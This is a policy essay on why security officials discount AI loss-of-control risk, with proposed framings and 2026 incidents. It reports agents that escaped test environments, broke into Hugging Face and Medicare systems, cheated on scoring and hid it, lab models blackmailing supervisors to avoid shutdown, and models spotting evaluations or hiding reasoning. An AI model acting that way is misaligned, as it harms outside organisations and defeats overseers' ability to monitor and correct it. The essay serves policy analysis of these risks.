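Officials can fail to act on an argument because they don't believe it, or because they believe it but have more pressing work. The survey has a clear example of the second reason, though not about loss of control. The Institute for Security and Technology reports that 87% of respondents thought AI could work out sensitive information from public or commercial sources, but only 6% ranked this among their top three threats.

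Some forms of loss of control rank high among this audience's concerns. When Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked about the risks of bringing AI into the armed forces, 62% of respondents put in their top three the concern that AI would speed up operational decisions beyond humans' capacity for command. That concern ranked first, ahead of weapons that kill without human authorisation and enemy AI eroding American superiority. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that enough disruption can make people lose control even if no AI system gains it. By that definition, a headquarters that can't keep up with its own software has lost control, so this audience's main worry about military AI is a form of loss of control.

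National security and foreign policy professionals are less persuaded by the narrower claim that an AI system might pursue its own aims, evade the people in charge and resist shutdown. Respondents' comments on it were divided. Some called misalignment and loss of control neglected, and one who expected warning signs still wondered whether officials would be "sufficiently prepared for the larger event". Others rejected AGI and superintelligence as guides to policy, and one wrote that the government could improve its AI without taking a view on whether either would arrive.

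People who reject AGI can still think AI is risky. One sceptic commented that people are vastly overestimating the gains from current AI and vastly underestimating its risks. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues call the sceptics "a vocal minority" but give no count of either group. Nearly all the respondents had already worked on AI, so outright disbelief may be more common among officials who haven't.

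### Catastrophe and extinction

CNAS argued in *Catalyzing Crisis* that catastrophic risks were less speculative than existential ones, closer to existing security priorities, and tied to AI capabilities that were nearer to development. It worried that these risks were being overlooked amid two more prominent debates, one about bias and discrimination and the other about human extinction.

The survey answers fit this advice, since respondents gave catastrophe higher odds than extinction. But CNAS was judging relevance, and neither CNAS nor IST tested whether officials respond better to one kind of risk than the other.

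Speakers who follow this advice can still discuss loss of control. CNAS itself counts it among the possible causes of a catastrophe. An AI agent that kept shutting down a payments network would be a national emergency even if it didn't threaten human survival. Mentioning loss of control only as the first step towards extinction encourages officials to judge it by the outcome they find least likely.

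### Harm without an enemy

The threat formula includes intent, which people who misuse AI have and a misaligned system lacks. Some respondents also argued that people can still manage systems that have no volition, which suggests that they found the lack of intent reassuring.

But the lack of an enemy can't be the main explanation, because respondents had many other worries that didn't involve one. One was that software would act too fast for a commander to keep up, which nobody would intend. Respondents to the nuclear section feared an accident more than a deliberate attack, and cascading failure came first among the security risks from interconnected AI systems. In each case, a professional can picture how the harm happens. For example, a false warning arrives, an officer trusts it, and there is no time to check. A speaker who says only that a superintelligence would "get out" hasn't described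 any such sequence. That omission probably weakens the argument more than the lack of an enemy does, though nobody has tested this.

### Nobody to deter or punish

Missiles, sanctions and prison sentences work partly by making people afraid of the consequences, and a program doesn't fear them. President Trump has resisted tighter AI regulation partly on the grounds that federal law enforcement can deal with people who misuse the technology, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026). That argument doesn't cover an AI agent that breaks into a company's network when nobody told it to.

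The company or government that built the system can still be a target of deterrence. In September 2026 a subcommittee of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security & Governmental Affairs held a hearing, *Rogue AI* (2026), on attacks by AI agents. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that lawmakers asked how liability could apply to developers' actions. *Superintelligence Strategy* treats uncontrolled AI as a third threat alongside rival states and rogue actors, and proposes deterring the states that race to build it.

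Liability and deterrence have to work before control is lost, because fining a developer won't stop a system that is already running on machines the developer can't reach. Investigators would also have to establish that no person gave the order, the sort of attribution problem that arises in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise. The explanation is therefore much stronger for an emergency than for the years before one.

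### No agency in charge

When an agency is responsible for a threat, its staff write assessments of it, ask Congress for money to address it and take the blame for missing it. Agencies were already working to counter biological weapons and cyberattacks long before either threat had anything to do with AI. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI, focuses mainly on weapons of mass destruction and cybersecurity, according to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), whereas South Korea's AI safety institute has loss of control in its mandate. The Senate held its hearing on rogue AI in a subcommittee responsible for disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census.

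Governments have begun to fill the gap. Stix and colleagues point to obligations on loss of control in California's Senate Bill 53, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. In October 2026 Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". According to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, it has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, and its charter includes a review of how the government learns about breaches and other incidents. But its proposals for responding to incidents are to rely on existing authorities, and Trump's announcement put American leadership first.

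The lack of an agency responsible for loss-of-control risk helps explain why officials who accept the danger do little about it, but it is a poor explanation for why others doubt the danger. Low concern among officials may also be why no such agency exists, since governments seldom create offices for dangers that few of their officials rank highly.

### Tests that look staged

Until the summer of 2026, most of the evidence for misaligned behaviour came from controlled simulations. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) mentions reports of models that tried to deceive their evaluators, or to blackmail fictional supervisors who were about to shut them down. Military officers take part in exercises throughout their careers and know how much the outcome can depend on who wrote the scenario. If researchers gave a model only two options, blackmail or shutdown, an officer can infer little from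 its choice about what it would do in an ordinary office.

AI agents broke into real organisations in the summer of 2026, but they had escaped during tests, so the old doubts about staging survived in a new form. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues ask what the test prompts said, and how outsiders can tell a model's real behaviour from the effect of badly written instructions. They also note that three disclosure reports varied in detail and rigour. The National Interest's *When It Comes to AI, Why Is ‘Out of Control’ the Goal?* (2026) complained in August that barely anyone had treated the escape of OpenAI's agents as a scandal. This understated the reaction, since members of Congress and state attorneys general had already begun asking questions.

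Some politicians saw the incidents mainly as cyberattacks. *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026) reports that Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds wrote to Clayton in November 2026 about growing cyber threats. Their examples included a rogue AI that had disrupted banking services, flaws that AI had found in a programming language, and data breaches at Japanese companies. They asked for better defensive tools and for security standards for autonomous agents. Such standards could also limit the damage from a misaligned agent, but a listener who thinks of a rogue agent as another kind of hacker may never ask why it attacked.

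### "Misaligned" heard as "doesn't work well enough"

Someone who has dealt with bad military software may take "misaligned" to mean only that a model doesn't work well enough. One respondent complained of "almost total reliance on LLMs [large language models], which are highly unreliable". Another wrote that companies' models "fail drastically in NatSec settings today". Many thought such models will always make things up, and one argued that nobody should use AI for intelligence or national security decisions.

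The difference between the two faults becomes important as the software improves. Suppose the army asks an AI agent to raise the share of its trucks that are ready for use. An unreliable agent misreads maintenance records, and its next version misreads fewer of them. A misaligned agent raises the figure by marking broken trucks as ready, and its next version may hide this better. An official who expects an upgrade to fix the misaligned agent, as it would the unreliable one, will be wrong.

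For now, the confusion does limited harm. Respondents who distrusted the software wanted human checks, and others wanted independent testing. Both measures also guard against misalignment. Only 10% of all respondents said developers should prioritise systems that are both general-purpose and highly autonomous. Khlaaf and Myers West point out that governments have not agreed on risk thresholds for AI like those that engineers apply to defence systems. An official can demand such thresholds without believing that software could have aims of its own.

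But this agreement depends on the software being unreliable. Once it works dependably in everyday use, people who objected only to its errors will have less reason to keep checking it. They could relax their checks just as the models become better at hiding faults.

### The fear of helping China

One obvious response to loss-of-control arguments is to slow down, which many in the administration think would help China. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", Khaleej Times reports. He added that coming second would increase the risks from adversaries, including some that nobody has identified yet. People who think this way have a motive to discount the warning because they can't accept the remedy. CNAS expressed a milder form of the same concern in 2024, when it told practitioners not to fixate on worst cases and so neglect to pioneer a technology it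 called strategically indispensable.

In those remarks, Clayton was comparing risks and did not deny that AI could escape control. They are better evidence that he considers this risk a low priority than that he doesn't believe in it. Slightly more of the survey's respondents leaned towards safety than towards speed, so they were also less committed to speed than the White House is. Fear of China therefore explains the current administration's policy better than it explains the wider profession's opinions.

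CNAS gave a reason to think caution might have fewer drawbacks than officials fear. A better understanding of the large risks could help the United States avoid an accident that turned the public against AI and held back its development. Even an official who doesn't want to slow down at all can accept this argument.

### Warnings from the people who sell it

Many of the best-known warnings come from company heads. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*. His company continues to build more advanced models. A suspicious official may hear such a warning as a boast about the product's power. One respondent to the survey expected companies to keep manipulating the definitions of AGI and superintelligence "to create hype for investment".

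Others blamed the government's own lack of expertise, which they feared companies would use to shape policy for profit. These comments are direct evidence of distrust, but most are about exaggerated claims of what AI can do, so they don't show that respondents discount warnings about loss of control for the same reason.

An official who ignores Anthropic's warnings out of distrust should give no more weight to its assurances that its models are under control. Some warnings also come from people who don't run AI companies. More than 1,000 researchers and engineers at these companies signed an open letter in 2026 saying that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems, though many signers presumably own shares in their employers. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compares the companies' pursuit of superintelligence to Russian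 roulette.

### The sceptics' case

Some officials discount loss of control because they have thought about it and find the argument weak. A lasting loss of control requires four things. A system must be able to evade oversight and carry out long plans, it must tend to use those abilities against its operators' wishes, somebody must give it enough access to do serious damage, and every attempt to regain control must fail. If each step has a 50% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all four is about 6%. If each has a 20% chance, it is below 0.2%.

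Current systems also have weaknesses. In September 2026 the survey's lead author told the Institute for Security and Technology that these systems forget earlier tasks after training on new data, and still fall short on adaptability and reliability in complex environments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large group of experts, defines loss of control as occurring when regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. None of that summer's disclosed break-ins appears to meet this definition. A sceptic can fairly say that the people responsible for agents that got loose have so far managed to stop them.

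Acting on a weak argument also has drawbacks. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover is overblown. He told TVW that "capture and centralized control of AI" is the biggest danger, because people will get their information through AI. Other critics fear that talk of doomsday distracts from present harms and could lead to rules that favour large companies over small ones. An official with a fixed budget could add that money spent guarding against a hypothetical AI escape can't be used to patch a water company's computers.

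### The best reply

The sceptics' multiplication is correct, but its result depends on the numbers used. Greater capability could raise the chance of all four steps at once, because a more capable system is better at evading oversight, gets more access and is harder to stop. If each step has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the total is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. All these figures are invented, so arithmetic alone can't settle the argument. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes experts' disagreement to different expectations about AI's future capabilities, how systems will tend to behave and how people will deploy them, which are the same things needed to estimate the probabilities.

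The record of 2026 also provides little evidence about more capable systems. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* tells policymakers to treat its findings as "a monitoring baseline, not a risk ceiling". It calls the risk endogenous, meaning that it arises within the AI system itself. The risk can therefore grow with each new model, even if the number of terrorists and criminals stays the same.

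A sceptic can accept this and still think that catastrophe is unlikely. The international report says that managing a loss of control could require substantial advance preparation, but it also calls the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk "unusually ambiguous". Better measurement would help both sides because it reduces the risk of both overreaction and inaction. This reply justifies testing, monitoring and a rehearsed way to shut a system down, but it doesn't provide enough evidence for more drastic remedies or for telling officials that loss of control is likely.

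### What better wording can and can't change

The table gives a judgement on each explanation, based on the evidence above.

| Explanation | Would better wording help? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| No adversary with intent | Yes, if the speaker describes how the harm happens | Well-documented incidents |
| Nobody to deter or punish | A little, by naming the developer | Liability rules and tested ways to shut systems down |
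| No agency in charge | No | A mandate, staff and authority to act |
| Tests that look staged | A little, by admitting their limits | Published prompts and independent repeats |
| "Misaligned" heard as "unreliable" | Yes, with an example of a capable system hiding a fault | Tests that separate the two faults |
| Caution helps China | A little, by asking for safeguards that cost little time | Evidence of how much delay safeguards cause |
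| Distrust of companies | No, though a different speaker might | Government testers with access to the models |

Better wording helps most when listeners have misunderstood the claim. It does little to persuade an official who understands the claim but thinks each step is improbable. That official would need to see tests, run by people with no product to sell, of whether capable systems evade oversight without being prompted to. According to TVW, the administration has chosen a voluntary arrangement under which developers let US intelligence agencies screen frontier models before release. That screening could provide some of the evidence if it tested for evasion as well as dangerous skills.

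## Stating loss of control in security terms

Several specialists have tried to describe loss of control in terms that security professionals already use. The phrase itself is a poor starting point because this audience already has other meanings for it. To a pilot, it can mean an aircraft leaving its intended flight path. In Pentagon documents, it can mean an adversary gaining control of a nuclear weapon, or the theft of information. In their playbook on loss of control, *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) looked for a definition in defence, aviation and nuclear safety that would carry over to AI, but didn't find one.

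### The misaligned system as an insider

The memorandum *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) argues that agencies should treat AI models with sensitive access much as they treat cleared staff. Its co-authors include Mark Beall, the former Pentagon official who ranks AGI above nuclear weapons.

The argument starts from the US government's 2012 definition of an insider threat. An insider has authorised access and uses it to harm national security, "wittingly or unwittingly". Because the definition covers carelessness as well as treason, an analyst can apply it to an AI system without deciding whether the system can have intentions.

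AI models now run on the Pentagon's classified networks, and its generative AI platform has passed 1.3 million users. In laboratory tests, models have leaked information, blackmailed people, sabotaged tasks and tried to copy themselves elsewhere, all of which would be insider offences if a cleared employee did them. But most insider-threat rules define an insider as a person, so existing programmes may not cover AI models.

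Pistillo and colleagues propose an AI counterpart to each measure agencies use on people. Adversarial testing in the setting where the model will be used replaces the background check. Continuous monitoring replaces continuous vetting. A list of disqualifying behaviours, with a quick way to cut off the model's access, replaces the procedure for revoking a clearance.

Calling the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people overstates the case. Those who make the claim concede that misbehaviour in a contrived test doesn't mean a model will behave that way in use. An AI system also differs from a human insider in ways that affect the remedy. It has no debts, grievances or foreign contacts for investigators to find, and it doesn't fear prison.

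Unlike a human insider, an AI model can also be deployed in many copies, all of which share any flaw it has. Suppose an agency has 1,000 analysts, each with an independent 0.1% chance of betraying it in a given year. It should expect about one traitor a year, and ten in the same year would be extraordinarily unlikely. Now suppose it uses 1,000 copies of one model, which has a 0.1% chance of carrying a dangerous flaw. The expected number of bad copies is still one, but there is a 99.9% chance that none are flawed and a 0.1% chance that all 1,000 are. Requiring two signatures on a risky action therefore gives little protection if both signers are copies of the same model.

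Some differences help the defender. An agency can record everything a model does, run the same test on it a thousand times, and remove it without a trial.

### A subordinate with the wrong objective

CNAS's *Off Target* (2026) starts with accidents that military officers know. In 1991 a software error stopped a Patriot battery from intercepting an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. In 2003 Patriots shot down a British aircraft and an American one. Engineers can check what conventional software will do by tracing its rules, but they can't do this with a neural network, which learns its behaviour from data.

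An upgrade may not fix a targeting system that has learned to pick the wrong targets, just as it might not fix the agent that marked broken trucks as ready. The system may only get better at finding the wrong targets. Its errors can also compound, because it keeps working towards the wrong objective and may resist correction.

An experiment with a simple video game shows how such a fault can stay hidden in testing. Researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right. It had learned to go right, which in training had looked exactly like going for the coin.

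CNAS presents loss of control as a problem of trust, but an officer might recognise it as a failure of command. Commanders state the purpose of an operation so that subordinates can adapt when the plan breaks down. A system that has learned a substitute for that purpose will follow the plan well but go wrong when conditions change, as they usually do in war.

This wording could also clear up confusion at the Pentagon. Hegseth's memorandum accepted the risks of "imperfect alignment" without defining the term. CNAS found a definition in the glossary of the department's AI office, which describes alignment as a measure of whether models "represent human preferences or values". An officer who read that definition might think alignment is about politeness and not connect it with a system that selects the wrong target.

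Comparing loss of control to a failure of command is misleading about remedies. A commander can retrain a poor unit, but Anthropic's researchers found that hidden faults they had deliberately trained into models survived standard safety training. Punishing a model for reasoning openly about deception can teach it to hide the reasoning. An inquiry into a command failure looks for a bad order or a careless crew, but an AI system's developer may have caused the fault before any unit received the system.

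CNAS wants agencies to run exercises in which a red team plays a model working against its operators, with the access the model would have. It also advises them to buy from at least two independent developers, which would reduce the problem of identical copies.

### A hazard with degrees

Stix and colleagues suggest preparing for loss of control of AI much as emergency planners prepare for floods, without asking about the AI's motives. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss of control scenarios, but only 12 had enough detail for them to estimate the economic damage. They then divided loss of control into three degrees.

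| Degree | What happens | Approximate boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm, fairly easy to contain | Less than $1.4 billion in damage |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, containable at high cost | $1.4 billion or more |
| Strict loss of control | Permanent and maximal harm | Human extinction |

Stix and colleagues derived the $1.4 billion figure from a 2011 Department of Homeland Security risk assessment, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion. They adjusted that amount for inflation. The scale lets officials discuss runaway agents and extinction without implying that the first always leads to the second.

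The scale is supposed to combine severity with persistence (how hard the harm is to stop), but Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for both. Money is also a poor measure of many security losses. If an AI agent exposed the names of covert officers, the economic damage might be small enough to count only as a deviation.

The advice on preparedness doesn't depend on the scale. It covers where an organisation uses a system, what the system can reach and what it has permission to do. Officials should grant the fewest permissions each task needs, then plan for failures that spread to connected systems. These steps are useful whether a failure comes from misalignment or a plain malfunction, so someone sceptical about misalignment can support them.

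Calling AI a hazard leaves out its ability to respond to what people do, which hazards such as floods lack. Stix and colleagues warn that advanced systems might manipulate people into granting them more access, but an official who remembers only the word "hazard" won't plan for that.

### Ngo's misaligned coalition

In *Reframing AGI Threat Models* (2024), Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed a more radical change, which was to drop the distinction between misuse and misalignment. He argued that as AI systems become agents, misusing one will mean telling it to do something on its own. From then on, the harm looks much the same as if the system had started without being told.

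The defences overlap too. Monitoring users requires much of the same equipment as monitoring models. Finding a model that an enemy has secretly altered is technically similar to finding one that conceals its aims.

Ngo thinks it matters more who is involved and how powerful they are. If terrorists are the main biological threat, keeping powerful models closed makes sense. If states are the main threat, they will have such models anyway, and open models might help the defenders. He would therefore call a group of people and AI systems trying to seize power illegitimately a "misaligned coalition", without first settling who is in charge of it.

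This framing suits a security audience in the first hours of an attack, when defenders have to contain it before they know who is behind it. It works less well afterwards, when the right response depends on the source. A government can sanction a state or prosecute a criminal, but a faulty model requires a recall. Ngo's definition also covers only attempts to seize power, so it seems to exclude the agents that broke into organisations in 2026, apparently to score well on a test.

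### From a vague warning to an assessment

These restatements are too general to show an official what to do about a particular system. For that, a speaker has to turn a claim such as "its goals may differ from ours" into an assessment of one deployment.

In this invented example, a military command uses an AI agent to handle security alerts on a classified network. The developer trained the agent to reduce the number of unresolved alerts.

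| Element | Assessment |
|---|---|
| Actor | The agent, in all 40 copies running on the network |
| Access | Can read logs, close alerts and change user permissions |
| Possible harm | Closes alerts about real intrusions to meet its target, so a foreign intruder stays for months |
| Indicators | Alerts closed without a matching repair, gaps in the logs, requests for permissions the task doesn't need |
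| Responsible office | The official who authorised the agent to run on the network, with the insider-threat office monitoring it |
| Likelihood | Unlikely within a year |
| Confidence | Low, because the evidence comes from laboratory tests and from incidents elsewhere |

American intelligence analysts state likelihood and confidence separately. Their standards define "unlikely" as a chance of roughly 20% to 45%, and use confidence to describe the quality of the evidence. People who warn about AI often merge the two, so a listener can't tell whether they mean a small risk or a poorly understood one.

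The assessment also suggests a way to improve the evidence. The command could plant 50 fake intrusions and count how many the agent wrongly closes. If it wrongly closes 5% of such alerts, the chance of catching it at least once is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. This assumes that the agent can't tell the fakes from real intrusions, so the fakes would have to be very good. CNAS reports that in some alignment tests, one Anthropic model indicated more than 80% of the time that it might be under evaluation, compared with less than 10% for its predecessor.

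Naming the office responsible is probably the hardest part. If insider-threat rules cover only people, the insider-threat office can decline the job, and the authorising official may regard the agent as ordinary software. A speaker who learns this before the briefing can ask for a specific change, such as adding AI agents to that office's mandate.

### What AI agents did in 2026

The largest disclosed incident happened in July, after OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents in a supposedly sealed environment to measure their hacking skills. Chris Painter of the testing organisation METR told a Senate hearing that about 1,200 of them joined a shared message board and about 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports his testimony that the agents had found ways to cheat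 on their tests and spent days trying to hide it. AND Magazine's *The Intruder That Answers To No One* reports that the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's working systems between 11 and 13 July, and that OpenAI noticed only on 19 July.

Anthropic's *Investigating Three Real-World Incidents in Our Cybersecurity Evaluations* (30 July 2026) covers cases in which its models hacked other organisations during tests. The UK's AI Security Institute published a report on a security incident on 4 August. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite that incident as one in which a model broke through its boundaries and acted against real systems, so a government tester's involvement did not guarantee safety. A Chinese developer's model also escaped its test environment.

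The Australian case took longest to emerge. On 18 June, an unreleased OpenAI model got into non-public statistics held by Medicare, the national health insurance system, while looking for answers during an evaluation. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the breach, in an email to a public address. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), OpenAI said the model reached no personal health records. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the company's agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that officials might never have discovered the Medicare breach without the company's email.

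In a smaller case, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

On these accounts, the incidents would probably count as deviations on the scale that Stix and colleagues propose. Nobody knows how many others there were. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving misaligned agents. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that companies often disclosed such cases weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

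The insider comparison only partly fits these events. OpenAI's agents were insiders on OpenAI's own network, where an insider-threat programme might have caught them, but they attacked Hugging Face and Medicare from outside.

### How governments responded

In August, 51 House Democrats signed letters pressing OpenAI and Anthropic to explain the escapes (Stanciuc, 2026, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*). At the Senate hearing on 30 September, Josh Hawley, the Republican chairman, wanted developers to pay for damage their systems cause. Paul Ohm, a law professor, explained that criminal statutes traditionally require proof of human intent. He asked lawmakers to consider strict liability, which doesn't require proof of fault, when agents injure people or damage critical infrastructure. The day before the hearing, an advocacy group had sued OpenAI under California's computer-access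 law. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

Australia set up a task force, began to review government computer systems and considered making companies report AI incidents. OpenAI told the parliamentary inquiry that it would welcome such a rule.

Trump's Super Intelligence Force held its first meeting on 15 October. It agreed to address "model control and accountability" alongside cyber and biological risks and to commission a report on them, but discussed no new laws, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* lists a committee on reporting and response under Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, one on critical infrastructure, and one on law enforcement. A speaker can now name an administration official responsible for receiving reports of a runaway agent, though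 the task force is temporary.

### Were they ordinary security failures?

Another reading of these events is that companies ran hacking software without containing or watching it properly. Clayton, who leads the task force, gave the bluntest version, saying of AI systems that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." In *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (2026), Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, frames Congress's task as looking for "systemic failures" by companies and regulators, and puts evaluating those failures before designing regulation.

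A lot of evidence supports this. OpenAI's agents were hacking because OpenAI had given them hacking tests. Kwon called the Australian breaches accidental and "not super-sophisticated". If the environment had been better sealed, no outside organisation would have suffered, and better monitoring would have alerted OpenAI within hours. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also ask whether poorly specified instructions explain some of the behaviour.

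Poor containment explains how the agents got out, but not why they cheated and covered it up without OpenAI asking them to. That behaviour fits the narrow meaning of misalignment, since the agents pursued a high score instead of an honest result. It is not evidence that they wanted power or survival. According to AND Magazine, the investigators noted that the agents were deceiving an automated scorer rather than people. Only about 7% of the agents OpenAI launched took part in the break-in.

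Both the companies' failures and the agents' misalignment contributed. In the risk formula that FAS uses, weak containment was the vulnerability and the agents' behaviour was the threat. An official who sees only a security failure will strengthen containment, which is worth doing, but may not ask whether the next model will try harder to escape.

Counting escape attempts would help separate the two explanations. If agents with clear instructions rarely try to leave a well-sealed environment, the companies' mistakes probably explain most of what happened. If the agents keep trying, the models are also at fault. Reporting rules that cover only successful breaches would miss this evidence.

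### Whether the incidents changed minds

The incidents clearly changed what governments spent time on, but it is much harder to show that they changed what security professionals believe. The IST survey closed too early to measure their effect.

Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, gives a speech on threats every year, which allows the closest thing to a comparison over time. In October 2025 he said MI5 had to consider future risks from autonomous systems that might evade human control, and that ignoring the potential for harm would be "reckless", according to The Independent's *MI5 looking at potential risk from out-of-control AI* (2025). A year later he told a similar audience that "the alignment problem" deserved serious attention. LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail* reports that, among the ways people might misuse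 AI, he gave the most weight to biological weapons. He also announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre, which MI5 had launched that year, according to CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons* (2026). MI5 had put more staff on the subject by then, but McCallum was already worried about it in 2025, before any agent attacked Hugging Face.

In mid-September, well after the first disclosures, Trump told a technology conference that fears of AI taking over were "all a hoax", according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*. Two months later, his task force was discussing reports of AI-powered attacks. The White House may have changed its view, or it may have seen rogue agents as a cybersecurity problem, as Senators Cantwell and Rounds largely did in their November letter.

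At the Senate hearing, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research called the incidents "our warning shots". Senators from both parties took them seriously but worried that slowing down would help China. Joni Ernst, a Republican, treated the incidents, at least in public, as a reason to strengthen safeguards but not to pause or slow down.

Polls of the American public show widespread concern, but they are weak evidence that concern is growing. In an AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). The share who thought AI was harming society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, according to a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 people (The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). With samples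 of that size, a three-point rise could be chance.

The public still seems to worry more about misuse than about loss of control. A Quinnipiac University professor, commenting on the university poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), said Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. The poll came out on the day of the Senate hearing, more than two months after the attack on Hugging Face. If security professionals reacted in the same way, the incidents may have made loss of control more believable to them without making it worry them more than misuse.

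## Loss of control as a danger shared by the United States and China

Officials who take loss of control seriously may still regard it as a matter for American companies and regulators. Advocates make a further argument to diplomats, in three steps:

1. An AI system that escapes control can do damage in countries that had no part in building it.
2. The United States therefore can't protect itself by making only American systems safe, and China can't protect itself by making only Chinese ones safe.
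3. Each country gains when the other's systems become safer, even while the two compete.

The Medicare breach supports the first step on a small scale, since an American company's model got into an Australian government system without anyone ordering it to. But the argument depends on failures that spread, because some officials in Washington might not mind if a Chinese agent disrupted one Chinese bank. A more persuasive case for this audience is an agent in one country that attacks the other's military network without orders. The country under attack would have to decide within hours whether a government had ordered it.

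### Helping a rival to lock its warheads

The closest precedent is the help nuclear powers have given other states, including rivals, to prevent accidents and unauthorised launches. *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, examines when they give it. The United States had good reason to want electronic locks on Soviet warheads, because a rogue Soviet officer could have killed millions of Americans. In December 1962 the Pentagon's general counsel described the American locks in a public speech, partly so that Moscow would hear about them.

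The United States did not always help. Ding compares the Soviet case with China and Pakistan, where American officials held back, and with Russia after the Cold War, where American and Russian weapons laboratories worked together. He argues that the outcome depends on how complex the technology is. A speech is enough to pass on a simple idea, such as putting a lock on a warhead. Advanced safety technology also involves tacit knowledge, so specialists have to teach one another in person, which requires trust and can reveal how the weapons work.

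Some AI safety advice is as simple as the idea of putting a lock on a warhead. An American official could tell a Chinese one to check that test environments block outgoing traffic, and this would reveal nothing sensitive. Joint work on tests of AI models' hacking skill would be riskier, because a good test also shows developers what to improve. Methods that make a model follow instructions also make it more useful, whereas a lock doesn't make a warhead more powerful. The Americans also had a working lock in 1962, but nobody has an equivalent for AI to share.

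### Two countries that can race or pace

A simple game shows when the shared danger would change what governments do. Suppose the United States and China each choose between racing, which means building more capable AI as fast as possible, and pacing, which means accepting delays for testing and containment. Using invented numbers, a country that races while the other paces gains 10 points, and the other loses 10. If both make the same choice, neither gains an advantage. Each country loses 100 points if an AI system escapes human control, whoever built it.

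| Choices | Chance of losing control | Result | Chance halved | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pace | 2% | −2 each | 1% | −1 each |
| One races alone | 15% | Racer: 10 − 15 = −5; pacer: −10 − 15 = −25 | 7.5% | Racer: 10 − 7.5 = 2.5; pacer: −10 − 7.5 = −17.5 |
| Both race | 20% | −20 each | 10% | −10 each |

With the higher chances, if China paces, the United States gets −2 by pacing and −5 by racing, so it paces too. China faces the same choice, so mutual pacing is stable. But if China races, the United States gets −20 by racing and −25 by pacing alone, so it races. Mutual racing is also stable, although it leaves both countries 18 points worse off than mutual pacing. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or stag hunt.

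With the chances halved, racing is the better choice for each country whatever the other does. It gives the United States 2.5 instead of −1 if China paces, and −10 instead of −17.5 if China races. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both countries race and get −10, although each would get −1 if both paced.

### Why belief in the danger changes the diplomacy

In the prisoner's dilemma, a promise to pace does little by itself, because either country gains 3.5 points by breaking it. Diplomats would need inspections and penalties strong enough to remove that gain, and AI is much harder to inspect than uranium. In the assurance game, a country that breaks the promise while the other keeps it loses 3 points, so the diplomats' main task is to reassure each side that the other will pace.

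The reassurance doesn't have to be complete. If *q* is the chance that China paces, the United States does at least as well by pacing when

−2*q* − 25(1 − *q*) ≥ −5*q* − 20(1 − *q*), which gives *q* ≥ 5/8.

So American leaders would need to be at least 62.5% sure of China, which is a lot of trust between rivals but well short of certainty.

Both governments have to believe in the danger before either will pace. Suppose American leaders accept the higher chances and Chinese leaders accept the halved ones. China will then race whatever the United States does. American leaders who know this will race too, because pacing alone is their worst outcome. An official can therefore be fully convinced that AI may escape control and still support racing if they think Beijing is not convinced.

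This suggests an order for talks in which the two governments first compare evidence about the danger, then show each other that they take it seriously, and only then discuss limits. But the game leaves out a lot, including that companies may race whatever their governments promise, and that real governments choose many times, so each can watch the other and respond.

### From Bletchley to Lima

The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023. The declaration mentions unintended problems of control as well as deliberate misuse, but it gave neither country any specific obligations.

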